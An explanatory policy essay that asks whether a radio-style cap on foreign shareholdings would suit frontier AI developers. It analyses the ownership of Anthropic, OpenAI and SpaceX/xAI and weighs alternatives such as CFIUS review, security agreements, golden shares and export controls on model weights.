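One way to test whether a cap protects national security is to compare industries with and without one. By 1995 foreign companies owned several Hollywood studios and had invested in American cable television. Schmidt saw no sign that they had changed American culture, and Representative Rick Boucher of Virginia knew of no problem with foreign investment in cable. This is fair evidence that foreign owners do not usually turn to propaganda. It offers little evidence about sabotage, or about how they would behave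 in a war with their home country, because they had not been through such a war.

One argument for a cap is the case of China Telecom's American subsidiary, which lost its authority to carry international calls in 2021. The ownership cap did not cover that kind of authority. If it had, it would have kept the company out from the start, but so would a stricter review.

CFIUS figures give a rough idea of how rare dangerous purchases are. Lewis counts more than 2,000 notifications between 1988 and 2005, of which the president blocked one, a Chinese company's purchase of an aircraft-parts maker. The number of risky cases was higher, because most buyers who faced a full investigation withdrew or changed their plans. But even twenty risky cases would be only about 1% of notifications.

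Whether a cap is worthwhile at such odds depends on how much damage the rare dangerous owner could do. Let p be the share of excluded investors who would cause harm, D the damage each would do, s the share of that damage they would do anyway by another route, and B the benefit the country loses for each harmless investor it excludes. A cap is better than no rule at all if:

p × (1 − s) × D > (1 − p) × B

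Suppose, using invented figures, that one foreign investor in 1,000 is dangerous, that half the damage would happen even with the cap, and that each harmless investment is worth $10 million to the country. The damage from one dangerous owner would have to exceed about $20 billion to justify the cap. If a review would catch four-fifths of the dangerous investors, the cap could add protection only against the remaining fifth, and the threshold would rise to about $100 billion, leaving aside the cost of the review.

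Nobody knows the true values, and Lewis observes that American security officials tend to focus more on how bad an attack could be than on how likely it is. By that standard, a cap makes most sense for networks that carry military orders or that millions of people need in an emergency, and least for a single local television station. The FCC did nearly the reverse and for years was stricter with broadcasters than with telephone companies. Schmidt complained about this in 1995, asking why the government should worry more about who owned a television station in Indianapolis than about who owned the Pentagon's telephone company.

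## What foreign investors hold in frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not need a radio licence for that work, so section 310 does not limit their foreign shareholders. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, both sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to publish their shareholders' voting rights, but neither had to publish a total for foreign ownership. OpenAI has disclosed less than either.

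### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented of the three. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five main classes of stock. The table adds the number of board seats from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
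| A | The public and other investors | Share 49.9% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | Elects the other four directors | No |
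| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

This division does not depend on nationality. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A London fund that bought Class N shares from Amazon would therefore usually get votes that Amazon never had. RCA's ordinary shares, by contrast, seem to have lost their votes when a foreigner bought them.

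Anthropic's two largest known outside shareholders are American. Amazon had 14.6% of the stock after the November offering and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. Foreigners could therefore own at most about 72% of the company. This upper limit is very loose, but it is the only one that follows directly from the published stakes.

Foreign investors' stakes start at about 1%. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, owned roughly that much of Anthropic after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) describes GIC as one of the company's largest investors even at 1%, which shows how widely the rest of the stock is spread.

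The other known foreign holders have not published percentages. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) names the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* names the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix as participants in a funding round. A US prospectus has to name only holders of more than 5% of a voting class, so it can omit investors with smaller stakes.

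The listing added another foreign holder, TSMC Partners, an offshore subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It was one of seven companies that bought a combined $26.0 billion of Class N shares from Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not break the total down by buyer, but Zinner puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion, AMD's at $2.5 billion and Broadcom's at about $1 billion. That leaves about $12.5 billion for the other four buyers, so TSMC Partners can have bought at most 0.8% of Anthropic.

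### Anthropic under the radio tests

A range of 1% to 72% is too wide to be very useful, but the funding rounds narrow it. Dividing the money raised by the company's value after the round gives the fraction that investors bought. Each later sale of new shares shrinks that fraction. The table uses the round sizes and valuations in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* and the $1.5 trillion value at the offering in CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

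| Sale | Raised | Value afterwards | Fraction bought | Fraction left in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $93.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | 6.2% | 6.2% |

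If foreigners had bought half the shares in every sale in the table and kept them, they would now own about 14.5% of Anthropic. Half is probably too high, because American firms led or co-led all four private rounds. The estimate also ignores stock that Anthropic issued to employees and lenders, which would have diluted their stake further. But it leaves out earlier rounds, such as the one the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn led in 2021, and any shares foreigners bought from existing holders. Those would have to add another 5.5% of the company for foreign ownership to reach 20%.

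| Test | Foreign stock on this estimate | Limit | Result on stock | Rule for a board of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA charter, 1919 | 14.5% | 20% | Passes | All citizens when elected |
| Radio Act of 1927 | 14.5% | 20% | Passes | No aliens |
| 1934 Act, licensee | Up to 15.3% | 20% | Passes | No aliens |
| 1934 Act, parent | Up to 15.3% | 25% | Passes | At most one alien |

The 1934 figures are higher because they include TSMC Partners' non-voting stock. But a count that applied the 1934 Act literally would miss much of the other foreign-held stock, because most shares in listed American companies are registered to Cede & Co., the nominee of a New York clearing house. A fund in Edinburgh that holds shares through a broker is therefore not the owner of record, and its shares would count only if it voted them.

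Whether Anthropic passes the rules on directors is unknown. A US prospectus has to give directors' ages and careers, but not their citizenship.

A more serious weakness of all four tests is that they count shares. The founders' Class F share is one of roughly 18 billion shares, but it carries 50.1% of the general vote. If an alien had held it, it would have counted for almost nothing toward the old limits on stock. The same is true of the trust's shares, which carry the right to elect most of the board. The FCC's present method would do better because it counts votes separately.

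Anthropic's foreign shareholders have less voting power than their holdings suggest. Class A shares make up at most 72% of the stock and carry 49.9% of the general vote, so foreigners with 14.5% of the stock, all of it Class A, would cast about 10% of that vote. They would need 40% of the Class A shares to cast a fifth of it, and even if they held every Class A share, they could not outvote the founders.

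A 20% cap would probably exclude no foreign capital from Anthropic today. At the offering price, a fifth of the company was worth about $300 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from all investors by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). If the 14.5% estimate is right, foreigners own about $218 billion of stock and could buy about $80 billion more. The cap would exclude a large amount, about $780 billion, only if foreigners held close to the 72% maximum, and nothing in the funding history suggests that they do.

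### OpenAI

OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential registration statement, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The public cannot read the statement, so evidence about OpenAI's foreign investors comes mainly from the investors themselves.

The largest known foreign holder of OpenAI is SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. SoftBank reported a stake of about 11% in December 2025, after completing a $22.5 billion investment, and agreed two months later to invest another $30 billion. MGX has also invested since 2024, but the size of its stake is not public. SoftBank's stake alone would use up more than half of a 20% cap, so OpenAI is the developer most likely to be affected by such a cap.

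SoftBank owns 11% of OpenAI but cannot choose its board. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business and can remove them. At Anthropic, too, a body with special rights holds power that would normally come with shares.

### SpaceX and its radio licences

Of the three companies, the radio limits could legally matter only for SpaceX. It acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. It also runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that depends on radio spectrum and FCC authorisations, as Breaking Into Wall Street's *SpaceX S-1 Excerpts* shows.

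Several Gulf state funds bought shares in xAI before its merger with SpaceX, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion shortly before the merger. Their holdings became SpaceX stock. Section 310(a) bars foreign governments from holding licences, including satellite licences, but under the reading the FCC adopted for VoiceStream, the ban does not cover indirect stakes like these.

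The percentage limits in section 310(b) probably do not apply to Starlink's main service, because the FCC does not currently treat internet access as common carriage. In January 2025, a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's last attempt to do so.

SpaceX, however, is expanding a service that connects ordinary phones to satellites, and in September 2025 it agreed to buy spectrum licences from EchoStar, an American satellite company, for about $17 billion. If SpaceX sells telephone service to the public under its own licences, it could become a common carrier. It would then count as the parent of a licensee and would need FCC approval before foreigners held more than 25% of its equity or votes.

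SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts founder Elon Musk's share of the votes at about 82.4% after the June offering. Musk was born in South Africa but has been a US citizen since 2002. Even if every other shareholder were foreign, foreigners would have about 17.6% of the votes, below both the 20% and 25% limits.

The foreign share of SpaceX's equity is much less certain. Fortune (2026) put Musk's share at 42% before the offering. The new shares were about 4% of the company, so he would have about 40% afterwards if he neither bought nor sold. Foreigners could own any part of the other 60%. SpaceX could therefore be well within the limit on votes and far over it on equity, as News Corp's holding in Fox was in 1995.

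The cover of SpaceX's prospectus states no citizenship condition for either class of shares, though the detailed terms are in the description of the charter. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) covers an offer that Germany's financial regulator cleared for several European countries, and the company also offered shares in Britain, Australia and Japan. The charter therefore probably doesn't bar foreigners from owning stock, but it could still limit their votes, as RCA's did.

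Some foreign owners may be hard to identify. In 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported on court testimony that SpaceX had let Chinese investors buy stakes through the Cayman Islands and other offshore centres. A Cayman company would count as foreign under section 310 whoever owned it, but a Chinese investor in a Delaware fund would go unnoticed until somebody asked the fund who its investors were.

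Even if the 25% limit applied, it would affect xAI only because xAI and Starlink share a parent, SpaceX. The FCC could threaten the radio licences, but it would lose that leverage over xAI if SpaceX sold xAI to a separate company.

### Developers' reasons for taking Gulf money

Anthropic was at first wary of Gulf governments. In March 2024, CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds as a buyer of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of those shares.

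Sixteen months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kylie Robison of Wired published parts of the memo in July 2025. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without access to it. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about that. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

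The memo distinguished between taking money and handing over technology. Amodei still opposed large training data centres in the region, because an authoritarian government with that much computing power could use AI for military advantage or to put pressure on democracies. A purely financial stake would not give it that power. He saw a danger that investors would gain influence by promising future money. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, then refusing any concessions investors asked for.

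Amodei expected critics to call this hypocritical. He answered that a company can consistently want a rule against something for everyone, and still do it once the rule has failed and its competitors are doing it. This is reasonable, since a company that alone refuses the money is the only one put at a disadvantage. It is less convincing as a guarantee of future restraint, because the same reasoning would justify building a data centre in the Gulf once enough competitors had built theirs. Amodei himself described a race in which companies gain by getting ever closer to Gulf governments.

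Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's Series F round two months after the memo, and MGX followed in February 2026. Anthropic set a stricter rule for customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it does not sell, including China, because their governments could compel them to share data. That threshold is much higher than those in the radio laws.

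OpenAI went further in the Gulf in May 2025, when it announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, with the local technology group G42 and other partners. It presented such projects as a way to spread AI on democratic terms and give countries an alternative to authoritarian suppliers. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued similarly that if America turned Gulf states away, they would buy from China. Members of the House committee on competition with China replied that without new export rules, chip deals in the region would give China an opening to exploit. They were worried about computers and access to them, which a cap on foreign shareholdings does not cover.

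### Five routes to influence or secrets

An investor could gain influence over a developer or learn its secrets through voting rights and board seats, rights to information, the developer's need for more money, data centres on the investor's territory, or access to staff and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

A cap on votes directly limits the first route, but it adds little at these companies because the founders, the foundation or Musk can already outvote foreign shareholders or appoint the board without them. A board seat does not require a large stake. Spark Capital, an American venture firm, had a director on Anthropic's board when it owned about 0.7% of the company, with shares worth about $7 billion out of $965 billion. A foreign fund could have negotiated the same seat while far below a 20% cap. Only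 a separate rule on directors, like the one Congress repealed for radio in 1996, would prevent that.

Rights to information come from contracts. Before a company goes public, large investors often negotiate the right to see its accounts and budgets, and sometimes to visit and question managers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the documents Anthropic filed. Such rights usually lapse when a company lists its shares, but commercial partnerships can replace them. GIC describes its relationship with Anthropic as going beyond financial backing, according to *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026). That could include introductions to customers or early use of new models. A share cap affects these arrangements only if it keeps an investor's stake too small to qualify for them.

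Amodei worried that investors could gain influence through a developer's need for the next funding round. An investor could make it known that its next investment depends on a data centre or a softer position on export controls. A cap reduces this pressure only once foreigners have reached the limit, because they then cannot buy new shares and have no further equity funding to offer or withhold.

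Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure than it was in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed in October, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, so no single investor could soon leave it short of cash by withholding money. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. If revenue grew too slowly to cover them, it would have to raise more money from investors or lenders.

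Lenders and suppliers can apply the same pressure without owning shares. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for Anthropic's chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach. Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public documents. Both suppliers are American, and Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But a foreign lender could sign similar contracts, which a share cap would not cover.

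A government that hosts a developer's data centres has power over the developer without owning any of it. It can cut off the electricity, change the terms of the permit, or send police into the building. If the developer runs its models there, the machines hold copies of the weights, protected by encryption and by guards in a country whose government may want them. OpenAI would face these risks in Abu Dhabi even if MGX sold all its shares. A cap on foreign ownership could increase the risks if it led a company short of capital to use a foreign government's buildings and electricity instead of selling it shares.

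Access to staff and weights is the easiest route, because a spy needs neither shares nor a contract. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while working with Chinese technology companies. An investor who visits often and knows the researchers may find it easier to identify someone to recruit. But Ding already had access as an employee, and checking who owned Google's shares would not have exposed him.

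## Caps and their alternatives for investment in AI developers

Suppose Congress barred foreigners from holding more than 20% of the equity or votes of any frontier AI developer, with no exceptions. An official, probably at the Commerce Department, would check each company's foreign holdings and order it to reduce any excess. The radio laws are the real example of such a rule. The cap would stop foreigners from buying control through shares, but it would not cover their loans, contracts, data centres or spies. The government and the companies already use six other tools that might protect a developer better or at lower cost.

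### CFIUS review

CFIUS, a committee of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews investments one at a time. Until 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreigner control. By then officials were seeing more risky stakes below that level, and Takiguchi writes in *Economic Security as National Security* that they suspected some investors of designing deals to escape review. A 2018 law let CFIUS also review certain smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

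The law sets no minimum percentage for these stakes. CFIUS can review one if it gives the investor a board seat or observer, nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. For example, it can review a 3% stake that comes with technical briefings, but usually not a 9% stake that comes with only dividends.

The 2018 law probably covers a frontier AI developer because the rules apply to companies that hold certain personal data, such as health information, on more than a million people. Whether the developer's technology also counts depends mostly on export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of some advanced models on its export-control list. It removed them in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

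That change may also affect investors. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but investors must file if a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in one of these companies, or if the company makes critical technology subject to export controls, as CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* explains. Now that weights are off the export-control list, a developer's investors have one less reason to file. CFIUS can still review an unreported deal, even years later, but it has to find out about it first.

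In 2023 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reportedly made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sell its minority stake in Rain AI, a Californian startup that designed AI chips. Presidents have also become more willing to block deals. In *A Controlling Interest*, Pandya (2026) counts one presidential intervention in the first 36 years of the American system for reviewing foreign investment and nine since 2012.

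An investment review can deal with votes, board seats and rights to information. It does little about the influence a potential investor can have over a developer that needs money, because that investor has not yet bought anything. It also does not normally cover a data centre that the developer rents abroad.

Reviews can be slow for companies that raise money as often as AI developers do. Anthropic, for example, closed one funding round in February 2026 and the next in May. Some lawyers tell clients to allow five to six months for a review, and about a quarter of the deals in 2024 involved a second filing, often because the parties had run out of time to agree on conditions.

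The Treasury is testing a fast track, the Known Investor Program, for investors that often file with CFIUS. It follows President Trump's February 2025 policy, which promised allied investors easier treatment if they "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer in *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). Under the draft terms, an investor needs at least three cleared deals in three years, a clean record with CFIUS, and limited ties to adversary countries. For example, an adversary could own no more than 10% of the investor and could not have the right to appoint its directors. The Treasury asked for comments in February 2026 (Sidley, *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor*, 2026), and an official said in September that the program should start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce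 fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026). CFIUS would spend less time checking the investor but would still have to judge how sensitive each target company was.

Companies can use reviews of foreign investment for their own purposes, such as resisting a takeover. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review an unwanted bid from Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Trump blocked the purchase. Broadcom moved its legal home to the United States within weeks, and it now supplies Anthropic as an American company.

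A buyer whose deal the president blocks has little recourse, because Congress barred the courts from reviewing the president's findings. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought American wind farms, won a 2014 ruling that the government had denied it a fair process. But Takiguchi concludes that a foreign investor has almost no chance of getting a court to consider whether the president's decision was right.

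### Limits on an investor's rights

An AI developer can take an investor's money without giving the investor votes, a board seat or technical information. It can write these limits into its charter or the investment contract, as Anthropic did when it issued non-voting shares to Amazon and Google. The government can also require the limits in a mitigation agreement. This is safer because the company cannot waive them to please an investor whose money it needs.

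Limits on board seats can miss the access an investor gets by contract, as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows. After OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the relationship. But Microsoft kept its commercial contracts, and after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 it had about 27% of the company and rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. A foreign investor with a similar licence would still be a concern even without a board seat.

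The limits therefore have to cover every contract the investor signs, including those for computing or joint research. If they do, they close the routes through votes, board seats and information. The investor can still offer or withhold its next payment, and the limits do nothing about a spy on the staff.

### Proxy boards and security agreements

A company that does secret work for the US government needs a security clearance for its premises. If a foreigner could influence the company, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, can refuse the clearance or require protective measures. The rules on "foreign ownership, control or influence", as this problem is called, set no maximum percentage for foreign ownership. Instead, the company answers questions about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and about shares held in nominee names, so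 officials learn about some kinds of influence that a share cap does not count.

The measures become stricter as the foreigner's power grows:

- If the foreigner cannot choose a director, the board may only need to pass a resolution that keeps secret information from that shareholder.
- If the foreigner can choose a director but does not control the company, a security control agreement adds outside directors, who are American citizens approved by the government.
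- If the foreigner controls the company, a special security agreement lets it keep a voice on the board but restricts the company's access to the most sensitive secrets.
- Under a proxy agreement, a controlling owner hands its votes to American citizens with security clearances, who run the company independently. The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger.

BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, owns all of its American subsidiary, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers. The subsidiary works under a special security agreement. BAE's British executives can see its financial results, but much of its technology is closed to them. A 20% cap would have kept BAE from owning the business.

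These rules have a downside for shareholders. Pandya describes an argument by the legal scholar Andrew Verstein that the rules fill boards with people who have strong national-security connections but may lack business experience. A frontier AI developer needs directors who understand both national security and business, and probably has few candidates.

The larger problem is that the rules bind only companies that want secret work. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic early in 2026 over the military use of its models, and had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere by June. The dispute was not about foreign investors, but it did not stop Anthropic from raising $65 billion in May, so the threat of losing a clearance may not give the government much power over a developer with enough commercial customers. Congress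 could make similar agreements compulsory for all frontier developers, whether or not they work for the Pentagon.

### Bars on named countries

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction. It also bars a sold app from keeping an operational relationship with its former owner, such as cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see.

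The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then postponed its enforcement several times while his officials arranged a sale, which closed a year later. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% threshold.

ByteDance and MGX together own 34.9% of the new company, so it would fail a general cap of 20% or 25%. It passes the TikTok law because that law's limit covers only investors from four named countries, and MGX is from Abu Dhabi. The main advantage of naming countries is that a limit meant for China does not also restrict investors from places like Abu Dhabi.

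The cap's weakness is that an owner with 19.9% can still have considerable influence. TikTok's chief executive, who works for ByteDance's side of the business, sits on the new company's board. The new company also retrains an algorithm that it licenses from ByteDance. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had warned that a licence might leave the app dependent on ByteDance. The ban on operational relationships should have ruled out such influence, but the president decides whether a sale satisfies the ban.

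The law covers apps on which users share content, so Congress would need a new one for AI developers. The new law would also need a much lower ownership threshold, since no known investor from the four countries owns close to 20% of a leading American developer. A law that combined a low threshold with the ban on operational relationships could block influence through votes, information and contracts, but only for the countries on the list.

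### Golden shares

In January 2025 President Biden blocked the sale of US Steel to Nippon Steel of Japan. President Trump allowed the $14.9 billion purchase after the companies signed a security agreement and, in June, gave the US government a golden share with a veto over certain decisions.

Nippon Steel owns all of US Steel's ordinary stock, but it needs the US government's consent to move the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shift production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates makes that decision. The government also names one director.

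The threat of using the golden share has already changed a decision at US Steel. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told it that Trump would use the share to prevent this. RCA's admiral could argue with the directors but not block their decisions.

A golden share in an AI developer could cover decisions that a cap does not. The government could require the company to get its consent before moving weights abroad, training models in a foreign data centre or selling a division to a foreign buyer. The share would not stop a spy, and it might not reveal what managers told an investor in private. The veto can also easily serve other purposes, as in Granite City, where the dispute was about jobs in an American town. A president with the same power over an AI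 developer might be tempted to use it to influence the models' output.

### Security and export rules on model weights

The government can also protect the technology directly, whoever owns the company. The January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private. The rule covered such models if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The rule also included a warning to cloud companies to be careful when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed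 the control on weights 18 months later.

In between, the government used export law far more aggressively against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's account, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models.

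Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5. About 100 organisations could use the model again (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards.

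The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters that require a licence for particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

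The order shows that the government can act within hours to stop an American-owned company from sharing its technology, without owning any of the company. It also had the same fault as a blunt ownership cap, since a Canadian engineer in San Francisco needed a licence just as a Chinese officer would have.

Security rules try to prevent theft rather than control sales. They can require a developer to encrypt its model's weights, limit which employees can copy them and watch for unusual transfers. A California law enacted in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but largely lets them choose the measures. Strict security rules would be the best protection against someone like Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole chip secrets. Together with export controls, they can also reduce the danger from data centres abroad. They do not affect who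 votes at shareholders' meetings or who funds the next model.

Some export rules depend on who owns the recipient. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions on listed foreign companies to businesses in which they own at least a half share. The government has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

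### Three investors

Three hypothetical investors each want to buy into an American AI developer whose other shareholders are all American. A Norwegian state fund wants 8%, with no vote and no access to technical information. A Japanese manufacturer wants 30%, with ordinary voting rights and one board seat. A fund that gets most of its money from a Chinese state company wants 3%, with quarterly technical briefings.

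The table applies to a developer that does classified work for the Pentagon and needs a licence under export law before any foreigner receives its model weights or the unpublished methods behind them. The entries for CFIUS and the defence rules are predictions, because officials would decide each case.

| Tool | Norwegian fund: 8%, no vote | Japanese company: 30%, one director | Chinese-backed fund: 3%, briefings |
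|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% cap | Allowed | Must stop at 20% | Allowed, with briefings |
| CFIUS review | Probably no review | Probably approved, perhaps with conditions | Probably blocked, or allowed without briefings, if CFIUS learns of it |
| Limits on foreigners' rights | Allowed | Keeps 30% but loses its votes and director | Keeps 3% but loses the briefings |
| Defence security rules | Company reports the stake | Allowed under a security agreement | Company must end the briefings or risk its clearance |
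| TikTok-style bar at 20% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the fund directs the company |
| Golden share | Allowed | Allowed, unless the veto covers share sales | Allowed, unless the veto covers share sales or briefings |
| Export and security rules | Allowed | Allowed, but the director may need a licence to see technical material | Keeps 3%; briefings need a licence, which officials would probably refuse |

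All the tools produce the same result for the Norwegian fund, which has no votes and no access to confidential information. The results differ most for the Chinese-backed fund. The cap and the TikTok-style bar would both allow its investment and its briefings, because they are based on the size of a stake and its stake is only 3%. The tools based on what an investor learns would stop the briefings. Under the cap alone, the investor that most worried officials would get everything it asked for, while a company from an allied country would have to cut its planned purchase by a third.

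CFIUS could also make the Chinese-backed fund sell its shares, whereas a limit on rights would let it keep them. The difference matters if a large shareholding brings influence even without those rights. At Anthropic's offering price, 3% of the company was worth $45 billion, and managers might hesitate to offend an investor that held that much. But an investor without votes can do little with its shares except sell them, and if the company is listed, other investors can usually buy them.

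Whether the Japanese company could keep its 30% stake depends on the danger each tool is meant to prevent. Under a cap, the stake would be too large whoever owned it. CFIUS would consider whether this particular company might misuse its position, and the defence rules would let it keep that position if Americans guarded the secrets. If the company gave up its votes, the votes-only limit in RCA's charter would let it own all 30%, but the 1934 limit for licensees would not, because it counts ownership as well.

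The results also change if all three invest in the same developer. Together they would own 41%, so they would have to give up 21 percentage points to meet the cap. The cap does not determine which of them must sell. If the Chinese-backed fund had bought first, its 3% would count toward the cap and leave less for the Japanese company.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent American proposals from these two years about the ownership of AI developers would give the US government a stake. None of the leading proposals for these companies would cap foreign shareholdings.

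OpenAI suggested giving the US government 5% of the company and wanted other American developers to do the same (CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*). The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that the plan might need an act of Congress and that no other developer had agreed to join. OpenAI presented the plan as a way to share the profits of AI with the public.

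A government stake in an AI developer would create a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly raised the idea of a stake with Lutnick, who signed the order against Anthropic.

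Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue issue new shares to a public fund until it held half of every class of their stock. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put representatives on the companies' boards. They could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. Trump did not reject the bill or the general idea, and said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026).

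The bill would halve every existing holder's percentage, though it does not mention foreigners in setting the fund's share. A foreign stake of 30% would become 15% without anyone selling. At Anthropic, on a literal reading, the fund would receive half of the founders' special class and half of the public's voting shares, giving it exactly half of the general vote. It could block the founders but not outvote everyone else combined. A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

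The US government has recently become more willing to own parts of companies. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, lists the golden share in US Steel among positions Washington has taken in five public companies.

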